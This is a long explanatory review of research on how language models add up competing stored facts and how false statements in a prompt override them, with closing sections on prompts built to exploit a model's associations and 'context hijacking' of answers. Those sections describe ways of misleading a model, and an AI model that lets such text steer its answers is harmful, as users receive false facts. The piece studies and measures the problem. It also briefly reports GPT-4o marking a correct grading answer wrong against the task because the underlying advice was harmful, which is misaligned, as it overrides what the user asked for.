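Larger models seem better at using a fuller cue. When Sedova and colleagues stated the type of entity they meant, as in "company Apple", Llama 3 70B used the less preferred meaning correctly for all 49 names. The two smallest models they tested, with 7 billion weights each, did so for 69.4% and 87.8% of the names.

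## Inside the network: how competing answers are added up

How much a fuller cue helps depends on how the network combines the cue's parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward block adds information based on the vector itself. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

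After the last layer, the network compares the vector x at the end of the prompt with a direction uᵧ for each possible next token y. The match between them is the token's logit. Since x is the sum of everything the layers have added, the logit is a sum too, apart from a rescaling step:

zᵧ = uᵧ · x = uᵧ · c₁ + uᵧ · c₂ + … + uᵧ · cₙ

where each c is the contribution of one head or feed-forward block. Researchers can therefore measure how much a single head adds to the logit of "Warsaw" or "Paris". The measurement is less reliable for early layers, because later layers process their contributions further.

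### From a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all completed correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to part of the prompt in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, with the greatest effect in somewhat earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

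The network collects facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues translated that token's vector into words and checked the 50 top-scoring words against Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of the words appeared in those passages. For the American football player Joe Montana, the words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Most of this information came from feed-forward blocks in the early layers. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in later layers then extracted the requested attribute.

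This order makes interference possible. A token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so in "Marie Curie was born in the city of", the network processes "Curie" before it has any information about the relation. It therefore looks up many facts about her and selects among them later, whereas a perfect table would look up only her birthplace. Her other facts are present during the selection, even though the cue is complete. Some of what the network looks up is only loosely related. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top words included "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

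### Several weak sources, one sum

The selection step also raises the logits of wrong answers. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined this step mainly in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, using 106 prompts about ten relations. Some heads attend mostly to the subject and raise the logits of its attributes whatever the question is. One raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Other heads attend mostly to the relation and raise many countries at once, whoever the subject is, and the feed-forward blocks at the end of the prompt do much the same. Mixed heads attend to both and favour the right answer more strongly. The right answer usually ends up with the highest logit because all these sources add to it.

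The runners-up fit this account. Asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. The relation, "country", supports Belgium, and the subject, the Eiffel Tower, supports Paris. Asked where Alan Turing was a professor, the model ranked Manchester first and Cambridge, where he had studied, second.

A made-up example shows how a competitor can win. Suppose the prompt asks for the city of Marie Curie's birth and the sources add these amounts to four logits:

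| Source | Warsaw | Paris | Radium | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The relation | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Name and relation combined | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Softmax gives Warsaw 72% and Paris 26%. If the prompt also mentioned the Sorbonne, the Paris university where Curie taught, and this added 2 to Paris's score, the probabilities would be 27% for Warsaw and 73% for Paris, even though the contributions to Warsaw would be unchanged. Weakening the combined source from 4 to 2 would have a similar effect.

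"Radium" and "London" hardly matter, because only one source supports each. On this account, a large fan does harm mainly when many of the facts are of the same type as the answer. A model should make more errors about the birthplace of someone who has lived in ten cities than about the birthplace of someone with fifty facts of other kinds. Counting an entity's facts, such as its statements in Wikidata, would miss this difference.

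The combined source is necessary because separate contributions from the name and the relation cannot give the right answer for every fact. Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so Warsaw's score relative to Paris must be higher when the question is about her birthplace than when it is about her workplace. For someone born in Paris who worked in Warsaw, it must be lower for the birthplace question. The relation could not produce both results if it added the same amounts for everyone. Mixed heads could plausibly supply the extra signal, as could subject heads whose attention depends on the question.

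Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the side effects persist through training because softmax makes small amounts of support for wrong answers nearly harmless. They kept only prompts for which the right answer ranked in the top ten, and it usually ranked first. Their data therefore show wrong answers gaining support during successful recall, and it is an inference that this support also leads to errors. The inference fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that many errors about well-known people depend on associations with the name.

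When a model lists several answers, it must also avoid repeating itself. In the two models that Yan and Jia studied, when the prompt asks for a country's cities, attention brings the country's name to the end of the prompt and feed-forward blocks raise the logits of its cities. From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads attend to the cities already listed and lower their logits, and the feed-forward blocks strengthen this reduction. At least in correct lists, the listed cities also help raise the logits of new ones, which is the opposite of retrieval-induced forgetting.

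### Interference in a linear memory

A simpler device, the linear associative memory, shows where the overlap between facts comes from. It represents each cue as a vector kᵢ and each answer as a vector vᵢ, both with d numbers and a length of 1. It stores N facts by adding them all into one matrix:

M = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by the cue for fact j gives

M kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from every other answer, each weighted by how much its cue overlaps with the cue in the question. If all the cues were perpendicular, the overlaps would be zero and recall would be perfect. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. If a network stores more than d directions, some of them must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

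If the cues point in random directions, each overlap is about 1/√d in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The overlaps partly cancel, and N of them produce noise with a length of about √(N/d). The memory then scores each possible answer by how well it matches the readout. If the answers also point in random directions, only about 1/√d of the noise affects any one score. The right answer therefore scores about 1, with an error of roughly

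√N / d

when N is much larger than d. With 1,000 dimensions, the error is 0.1 for 10,000 facts and 1 for a million. Doubling the dimensions halves it. The memory can thus hold far more facts than it has dimensions, and its capacity grows roughly with d², the number of weights in the matrix. Less random overlap may be one reason why larger models recall more in the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted.

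Facts that share a cue behave differently. Suppose each cue mixes a part s for the person with a part q that is specific to one question about that person:

k = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) q

Any two cues about Curie then overlap by about ρ, while cues about different people still overlap only at random. The readout becomes

M kⱼ ≈ vⱼ + ρ × (the sum of Curie's other answers) + random noise

The middle term does not shrink as d grows. It gains another answer with each fact about Curie, so it depends on the fan, whereas random overlap depends on the total number of facts in the memory.

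If ρ is one half, the right answer scores 1 and each of Curie's other answers scores 0.5. Multiplying the scores by 8 gives logits of 8 and 4. If we ignore the noise and all unrelated answers, the right answer's probability is 98% when Curie has two facts, 86% when she has ten and 53% when she has fifty. It is still the most likely answer in each case.

Noise can turn this loss of probability into errors. With 40,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the noise in each score is about 0.2. Any one unrelated answer then outscores the right one about 0.02% of the time. For any one of Curie's other answers, the figure is about 4%, because its score is only half as far below the right one's. There are far more unrelated answers, so an overloaded memory makes both kinds of error, as the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues did.

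Whether a large fan does harm therefore depends on ρ, which training can change. If a network forms a separate cue for every combination of person and relation, ρ is close to zero and a large fan does no harm. Ravfogel and colleagues' networks evidently formed such cues when they had enough capacity. Bajpai and colleagues' comparison of internal states is the closest thing to a measurement of ρ in a large released model, but it was inconclusive.

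Answers can overlap, just as cues can. Chughtai and colleagues found that the same heads handle closely related attributes, such as "France" and "Paris" or "basketball" and "NBA". They take this as a sign that the network stores such pairs together in superposition. Retrieving one would then partly retrieve the other, even if no other fact shared the cue.

### Finding an item in the prompt

Models also add up several signals to retrieve facts stated in the prompt. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models (2 to 72 billion weights) lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one person. They then replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from a different prompt, in which Ann came second, she loved pie, and the question was about her.

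The answer shows which signal the model used. "Jam" means it went by position, because jam belongs to the second person in the original list. "Ale" means it looked for the item paired with Ann. "Pie" means the inserted state pointed directly to that word. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a food that was not in the original list, the model did not name it, which confirmed that the state held a pointer and not a copy of the answer.

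In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were neighbours of the item in that position. The positional signal became less precise as the list grew, and the other two signals compensated. A formula that adds the three signals predicted the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1:

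logit of item i = w₁ × (bell curve around the position) + w₂ × (1 if i is paired with the name) + w₃ × (1 if i is the target of the pointer)

The weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the item's place in the list, and the bell curve is wider for items in the middle. Using position alone gave a score of 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all items as equally likely.

Each person in these lists has only one item of each type, so the experiments vary the length of the list but not the fan. They still suggest why repeated updates are hard. If "visual art" has had a hundred values, a search for the value paired with "visual art" finds all of them, and the model has to use position to find the newest. In the stream that Wang and Sun used, most of the current values were not at the very end, where position works best. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by examining a network's internal states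 during that task.

### Changing single heads

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, the stored answer and the prompt's answer compete in the same sum. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this with prompts such as one that stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights gave the stored capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26%.

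The model gave the stored capital more often when the country appeared frequently in its training text. It was less likely to accept a stated city that was frequent, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. Yu and colleagues counted mentions of each place, not the number of facts associated with it, so these are effects of frequency rather than fan.

They then looked for heads that consistently favoured one of the answers. Multiplying the output of one such "memory head" by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. With this change, the frequency of the country and the city no longer mattered. Increasing the share of stored answers was harder, as strengthening the same head raised it only to 50%.

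One head out of 384 can decide the outcome, but the negative multiplier exaggerates its normal role. Multiplying by −0.7 reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it, as multiplying by zero would, so the head suppresses the answers it normally supports. The head mostly promotes geographical words. On questions about other subjects, the same change made both the stored and the stated answers less common, so the head does not control the choice between memory and prompt for all subjects.

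*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small completed 96% of the 10,000 prompts with the stated answer (here, Google) . Two attention heads in its last layers supplied about 70% of the support for the stored answer (Apple) over the stated one. When the researchers switched off both heads, the share of stored answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

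These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than recalling "Apple", so the model answered "Apple" if that was the next strongest candidate. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the two heads' attention to the stated answer by five, which raised the share of stored answers to about 50%. The same change to three heads in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

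The models also gave the stored answer more often when the two answers had similar meanings, and this effect was stronger in larger models. At the highest level of similarity, the Pythia model gave the stored answer in almost 45% of cases. We would expect this if similar answers have overlapping directions, since mentioning one would partly support the other.

### What later studies found

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated these experiments in 2025. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main results but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the models completed correctly, but even without a false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. Over half of the prompts were about cars or electronics,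 and many product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007".

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated out the 62% of GPT-2 prompts in which the subject's name contains the right answer. When they multiplied the heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the right answer for 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the right answer nor the one stated in the prompt. Lowering the logit of "Google" evidently helps only if the stored fact is strong enough to take its place.

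The table shows how often models gave the stored fact before and after researchers strengthened the heads.

| Model and prompts | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original prompts | Ortu and colleagues | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, only facts it knew | Dotsinski and colleagues | 5% | 45% |
| GPT-2 small, prompts ending in a question | Dotsinski and colleagues | 50% | 64% |
| Pythia 6.9B, original prompts | Ortu and colleagues | 30% | 50% |
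| Pythia 6.9B, answer not in the name | Campregher and colleagues | 30% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dotsinski and colleagues | 15% | 22% |

For GPT-2, changing the wording had about as much effect as changing the network. Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of stored answers from 5% to 50%. Campregher and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the form of the two sentences. GPT-2 gave the stored fact in only 45 of 10,000 cases when both sentences had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", but in 2,186 cases when only the first did. When GPT-2 seemed to accept a false claim, it was probably often just continuing a repeated pattern.

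In the tests by Dotsinski and colleagues, the share of stored answers also depended on the first word of the prompt. It fell from 5% to 2% when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and rose to 6% with "Assess". With the heads strengthened, stored answers outnumbered stated ones mainly for cars, computers and internet services, while stated answers were still more common in most other subject areas.

A head can have opposite effects on different kinds of answer. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia that supported the stated answer when the answer was a place, but the stored answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would have missed it.

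Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads in Ortu and colleagues' study suppress only falsehoods. They put a true statement in the prompt, such as that Apple developed the iPhone, and multiplied the heads' attention. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, this should have done no harm. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when the attention was multiplied by five, and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten, often producing "the" or "also" instead of the answer. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, which would be useful for avoiding repetition in lists. Strengthening them to defend against false statements in a prompt would also make a model worse at using true ones.

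### Cause and model size

Switching off these two heads gives good causal evidence that GPT-2 depends on them for most of the few cases in which it keeps to the stored fact. Campregher and colleagues also strengthened random heads in the same layers and saw little change at multipliers up to ten, so the effect of strengthening the two heads does not come simply from disturbing the network. But strengthening a head well beyond its normal range shows only that it can decide the answer, not that it usually does.

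These experiments show that a stored answer and a stated one compete through additions to their logits, and that weakening one can lead the model to give the other. None of them varied how many facts the model had learned about an entity, so they do not show that learning many facts about an entity weakens the stored answer.

It is also unclear how far the results for single heads apply to larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the head that most favoured the stated answer had about the same small effect as strengthening the two that most favoured the stored one. Many heads may each contribute a little, or the method may have missed the important ones, since about half of each answer's logit appeared only in the last layer. Larger networks may also compensate for changes. When Yan and Jia blocked one route by which attention raised the right answers, the feed-forward blocks raised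 them more, so removing a component can make it look less important than it is.

Dotsinski and colleagues used base models, which had no further training to follow instructions or distinguish a user's claims from their own text, and they caution against applying the results to chatbots. The additive account has broader support, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of signals in models with up to 72 billion weights. But the facts they tested were all in the prompt, so competition among stored facts in models of that size remains largely unexamined at this level of detail.

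## How readily a prompt overrides a stored fact

A model is sometimes right to follow its prompt instead of a stored fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of Argentina, who were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has Argentina stored as the champions, but it should answer Spain when a prompt reports Spain's win.

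A model should follow the prompt when it corrects a false or outdated stored fact. When the prompt is false, the model should keep the stored fact and ideally point out the disagreement. The prompt can also be outdated, such as a 2023 article that calls Argentina the World Cup champions. A model that has learned about the 2026 final should then answer "Spain", unless the question is about 2023. Models often can't tell these cases apart, because a sentence about an event after their training could be real news or made up.

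Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the task also makes a difference. Someone who asks what a document says wants the document's answer even if it is false. In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to grade an answer drawn from a passage that recommended putting motor oil on a tooth. The answer matched the passage, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful.

A low override rate is good only if the model still accepts corrections. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects. Each came with a document containing either the right answer or an altered one. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the false value 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time.

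### Measuring persuasion and susceptibility

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in probability. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the probabilities of all the answers. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where a is a possible answer and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves this average unchanged, and it rises as the probabilities move away from it. The susceptibility of an entity, for a given question about it, is the average persuasion score:

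χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the answer A. Susceptibility is thus the amount by which knowing the context reduces that uncertainty.

Suppose a test has two equally likely contexts, one stating that a country's capital is London and the other that it is Oslo. For Poland, the model gives Warsaw a probability of 80% and the stated city 20%. Averaged over both contexts, Warsaw has 80% and the other two cities have 10% each. The London context leaves Warsaw at its average and doubles London's probability, so its persuasion score is 0.8 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 2, or 0.14. The Oslo context has the same score, so Poland's susceptibility is also 0.14. For an invented country, the model might give the stated city 80% and some fixed guess 20%. The susceptibility is then 0.8 ln 2, or 0.55. If the context fully determined the answer, the susceptibility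 would be ln 2, or 0.69.

These scores measure how far an answer moves but not in which direction, so susceptibility is not interchangeable with the rate of override. A true statement that makes an uncertain model confident can score as high as a false one that leads it to a wrong answer. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts that changed the model's answer to match them had higher persuasion scores than contexts that left it unchanged. The difference was significant for 59% of relations with open questions, but only 34% with yes-or-no questions.

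### Familiar entities

Du and colleagues used 122 relations from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they took 50 real entities, had GPT-4 invent another 50, and wrote 600 short contexts. Some contexts stated a fact plainly, some added a word such as "definitely", and some denied the fact. They measured susceptibility in six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

In the model with 6.9 billion weights, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities to offset the influence of the context.

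Among real entities, susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared close together more often in the training text. This frequency effect was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.23 in the 6.9-billion-weight model. The experiment's design may have made it look weaker than it is, because only six of the 600 contexts mentioned any given entity. Each entity's score therefore mostly reflects how much statements about other entities shifted the model's answer. Du and colleagues found that contexts mentioning the entity were more persuasive for nearly every relation.

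Yu and colleagues had found a similar effect of frequency when the prompt contained a false statement about a country's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2026 on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights, estimating each country's frequency from how common its name is in general text. For frequently mentioned countries, 17 of the models clearly gave the stored capital more often despite the false statement. The effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.

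Qwen3's training text is about 120 times as long as Pythia's, so even rare countries may appear often enough for the model to learn their capitals thoroughly. Alternatively, general word frequency may be a poor guide to how often these countries appear in Qwen3's training text.

Larger models kept the stored answer more often for all six relations that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Some of this difference arose because some smaller models had no stored answer for the prompt to override. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, for example, could not name the author of any test book even without a false statement in the prompt.

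### Rates in newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and three older models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. In one test, a false sentence came directly before the question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In another, the model answered the question, was told that a new source disagreed, and then was given the false sentence and asked again. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was warned that the document might contain errors and told to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

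| Model | False sentence only | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

The last column shows that telling the first three models to use their own knowledge removed nearly all of the override. The instruction would have done little if the false sentence had made the stored facts inaccessible. In the first column, then, these models seem to have followed the false sentence mainly because they took it as the source the user wanted them to use, even though some of the sentences were absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. DeepSeek and Llama often gave the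 false answer despite the instruction, which could mean either that they follow instructions less well or that the false sentence did interfere with recall.

Once a model had committed to an answer, popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, affected how readily it switched to the false one. For Claude, ten times as many page views cut the odds of switching by about 59%. The effect was similar in three other models but uncertain in Gemini, which almost always switched. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in this test gave neither answer, so its lower switching figures do not mean that it usually kept its original answer.

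Popularity may matter here simply because models know more about popular subjects. When the prompt contained no false sentence, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of the apparent overrides replaced one wrong answer with another. In a version where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the false answer for 57% of the questions it had originally got right and 83% of those it had got wrong. The main analysis did not account for this difference, so it can't show whether page views still matter among facts that a model knows.

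### Confidence and plausibility

A model's initial confidence is a more direct measure of how well it has learned a fact. Wu and colleagues recorded the probability that three models assigned to their own answers without a document, then gave them a document and measured how often they followed it instead. For every 10-percentage-point increase in initial probability, the models followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

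Across Wu and colleagues' test, models also followed a document less often the further its altered value was from the truth. One document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, while GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. The model adopted the document's figure when the researchers changed it to 45 mg, but kept its own answer when they changed it to 300 mg. It also accepted Sevastopol in place of Simferopol as a man's birthplace, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". False values close to the truth are also harder for a reader to notice.

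Both results suggest a simple defence, which is to have the model answer with and without the document and keep the answer it is more confident in. Wu and colleagues tried this after adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when given a document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, and it adopted about two thirds fewer false values. But it also kept a wrong answer despite a correct document roughly four times as often.

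Sun and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.2, answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge with a passage in the prompt, and found that its score depended heavily on how plausible a contradicting passage was. If the model's stored answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, then a passage that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is implausible. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

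This seems far worse than GPT-5.5's 6% rate of false answers under a similar instruction, but the tests differ in more than the model. Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences and warned of errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from existing collections of questions with two or more acceptable answers, so many of the passages were not false. A model that changes its answer after reading a good argument for a different one may be reasoning sensibly, even if it ignored the instruction.

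A stored fact can also interfere with an answer that should come from the prompt. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its stored answer.

### Wording and surrounding text

Whether a false statement overrides a stored fact can depend on how the prompt continues. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt stated a false one and then asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", the model gave the stored capital 95% of the time. Popularity and plausibility have smaller effects than wording, so an override rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to how a model behaves in general.

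Repeating the false statement increased override in the Pythia models. After one mention, models of different sizes preferred the stated capital to very different degrees, but a second mention raised its share to 85–97% at every size. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it increased override in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Placing unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question had mixed effects. It raised the share of answers that matched the false statement from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in other families.

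Interference may also weaken a fact stated in the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues surrounded the false statement with true ones about other countries' capitals, the Pythia models adopted it less often. With about 512 tokens of such statements, the 1.4-billion-parameter model chose the false capital 30% of the time when the false statement came first and 8% when it came in the middle. The other capitals may have competed with the false one, but the accurate statements could also have made the model more likely to answer accurately.

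These experiments used plain text without chat formatting and did not let the models write out their reasoning, so deployed chatbots may behave differently.

### What interference theory predicts

If associated facts interfere with one another, then among equally frequent facts, those with more competitors should take weaker context to override. In a human parallel, MacLeod and Saunders found that people were more susceptible to false details about items that selective recall had made harder to retrieve.

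ACT-R can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has stored two facts about a person, and when the prompt contains a false statement about one of them, the model gives the prompt's answer with 25% probability and the stored answer with 75%. Now suppose the model has stored 20 facts about the person, each mentioned as often as before. The link between the name and each fact becomes weaker by ln 10, or 2.3. If the name receives half of the attention, the stored fact loses 1.15 in activation. If activation works like a logit, this multiplies the odds in favour of the prompt's answer by 3.2, which raises its probability to about 51%, even though the false statement is no more persuasive than before.

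This prediction depends on how facts interfere. In the linear memory described earlier, a larger fan adds competing answers but doesn't change the right answer's score. The competitors lower the probabilities of the stored answer and the answer stated in the prompt by the same proportion, so the odds between those two stay at three to one. This kind of interference would make a model less certain but no easier to override, unless the answer stated in the prompt was one of the competitors. In that case, the false statement would add to the support that answer already had.

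Results from Du and colleagues come close to testing the prediction. They compared each entity's susceptibility with its number of links in YAGO for the relation being asked about, such as how many universities a person attended. This count is the fan of a particular question rather than of the whole entity. In all six models, the highest susceptibility scores fell as the number of links rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if competitors weakened stored facts.

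Du and colleagues, however, treat the number of links as a measure of familiarity, and they did not hold frequency constant. Entities with many links are probably mentioned more often too, which could hide an effect of fan. Most entities also have few links under any one relation, so those with many links form a smaller group, and a small group tends to have a lower maximum than a large one even if its typical score is the same.

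In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared 35 relations in three groups: those with one permanent answer, such as a place of birth; those with several permanent answers, such as a country's neighbours; and those whose answer changes over time, such as an athlete's team. They selected facts that a model answered perfectly and with high confidence, then asked it to imagine that a different answer was true. The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the new answer.

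| Model (7 billion weights) | One permanent answer | Several permanent answers | Changing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Alpaca | 73 | 86 | 85 |
| Llama 2 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40 | 39 | 53 |
| Falcon | 45 | 38 | 61 |
| Falcon Instruct | 30 | 33 | 53 |

Facts with several answers were easier to override in three models and harder in the other three. Entity frequency does not explain this split. Among the most widely covered entities, facts with several answers were easier to override in only two of the six models. If anything, they should have been easier to override, because an entity's mentions are divided among more answers.

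The selection of facts weakens this evidence. Across all the questions, models were less confident about relations with several answers, as we would expect if those answers compete. Fierro and colleagues kept only facts that the models were highly confident about, so they probably removed those that competition had weakened most. Also, when several answers can be true, a new one doesn't have to replace an old one. A model told to imagine that France borders Poland can still correctly name Germany as a neighbour.

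Facts that change over time were easier to override than permanent ones in most of the models. The changing relations had about as many answers on average as the permanent relations with several answers, which counts against competition among old and new values as the explanation. Fierro and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually identify changing facts from a model's internal state. The models may have learned which kinds of fact go out of date and, sensibly, accept updates to them more readily.

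Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted how often editors had changed a fact in Wikidata, then gave three models with 7 billion weights each a Wikipedia passage containing either the original answer or a substitute. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer 78% of the time for facts that editors had never changed and 61% of the time for facts they had changed repeatedly. The other two models showed the same difference. The number of edits predicted resistance better than popularity did, but a statistical model that combined both with several other predictors explained only 14% of the variation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, restates this finding without new data.

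If each edit adds a competing value, this result contradicts the interference prediction. But it is weak evidence about facts the models knew. Without a passage, Llama 2 correctly answered 13% of the questions about unchanged facts and 10% of those about changed facts. Most of the resistance therefore meant keeping a wrong answer. The switching rate also combines responses to false passages with responses to true ones that corrected the model.

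Jeripity Venkata tested popularity and number of edits as predictors of override in the newer models and found that only popularity predicted it. The edit count included all edits to an entity's Wikidata entry, many of them unrelated to the fact in the question, so it is a poor measure of how many values a single fact has had.

None of these studies varied the number of competing facts while keeping the frequency of each fact constant. Researchers could do this by training a model on invented people with between one and 50 facts each, stating every fact equally often, and then contradicting one fact per person in the prompt. The contradictions should range from a hesitant remark to a detailed passage, and the false answers should have no other connection to the person. If competing facts weaken the stored fact itself, a milder contradiction should be enough to override it when the person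 has many facts. If they only take a share of the probability, the odds of the stored answer relative to the false one should not depend on how many facts the person has.

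## Prompts built to exploit a model's associations

A misleading prompt can produce a wrong answer in at least three ways. In copying, the model repeats a word because it has just appeared in the prompt. In obedience, the model could recall the right fact but treats the prompt as the source the user wants it to follow. In competition, the prompt strengthens a stored association with the wrong answer until it outweighs the association with the right answer. Only competition would exploit the weakness that the fan effect reveals in people.

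*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) discusses a riddle that comes close to a pure case of competition between associated facts. It describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 answered "Presley", but the right answer is Elvis Perkins. The model cannot have copied "Presley" from the riddle, because the name does not appear there, and the riddle doesn't require the model to accept a falsehood.

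Most misleading prompts contain the wrong answer, so researchers need controls to tell the three causes apart. The table shows what each cause implies.

| Change to the prompt | Copying | Obedience | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It denies the wrong answer instead of asserting it | Still works | Stops working | Still works |
| It contains a related word instead of the wrong answer | Stops working | Stops working | Still works |
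| It concerns an invented entity | Works as well | Works as well | Works less well |

A model has no stored facts about an invented entity to counteract the prompt, so it will make more errors about one whatever the cause. It is more useful to compare how much the prompt raises the wrong answer's logit for real and invented entities. Researchers also need a version of the prompt with unrelated text of the same length, because extra text can change answers by itself.

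### Context hijacking

Jiang and colleagues define context hijacking as changing a model's answer with statements that are true or make no factual claim. All four of their example models completed "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". GPT-2 and a small Gemma model from Google switched to "Chicago" after a sentence stating that the tower is not in Chicago. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions switched only after a further true sentence about the Chicago River, and Llama 2 7B only after eight repetitions of the denial.

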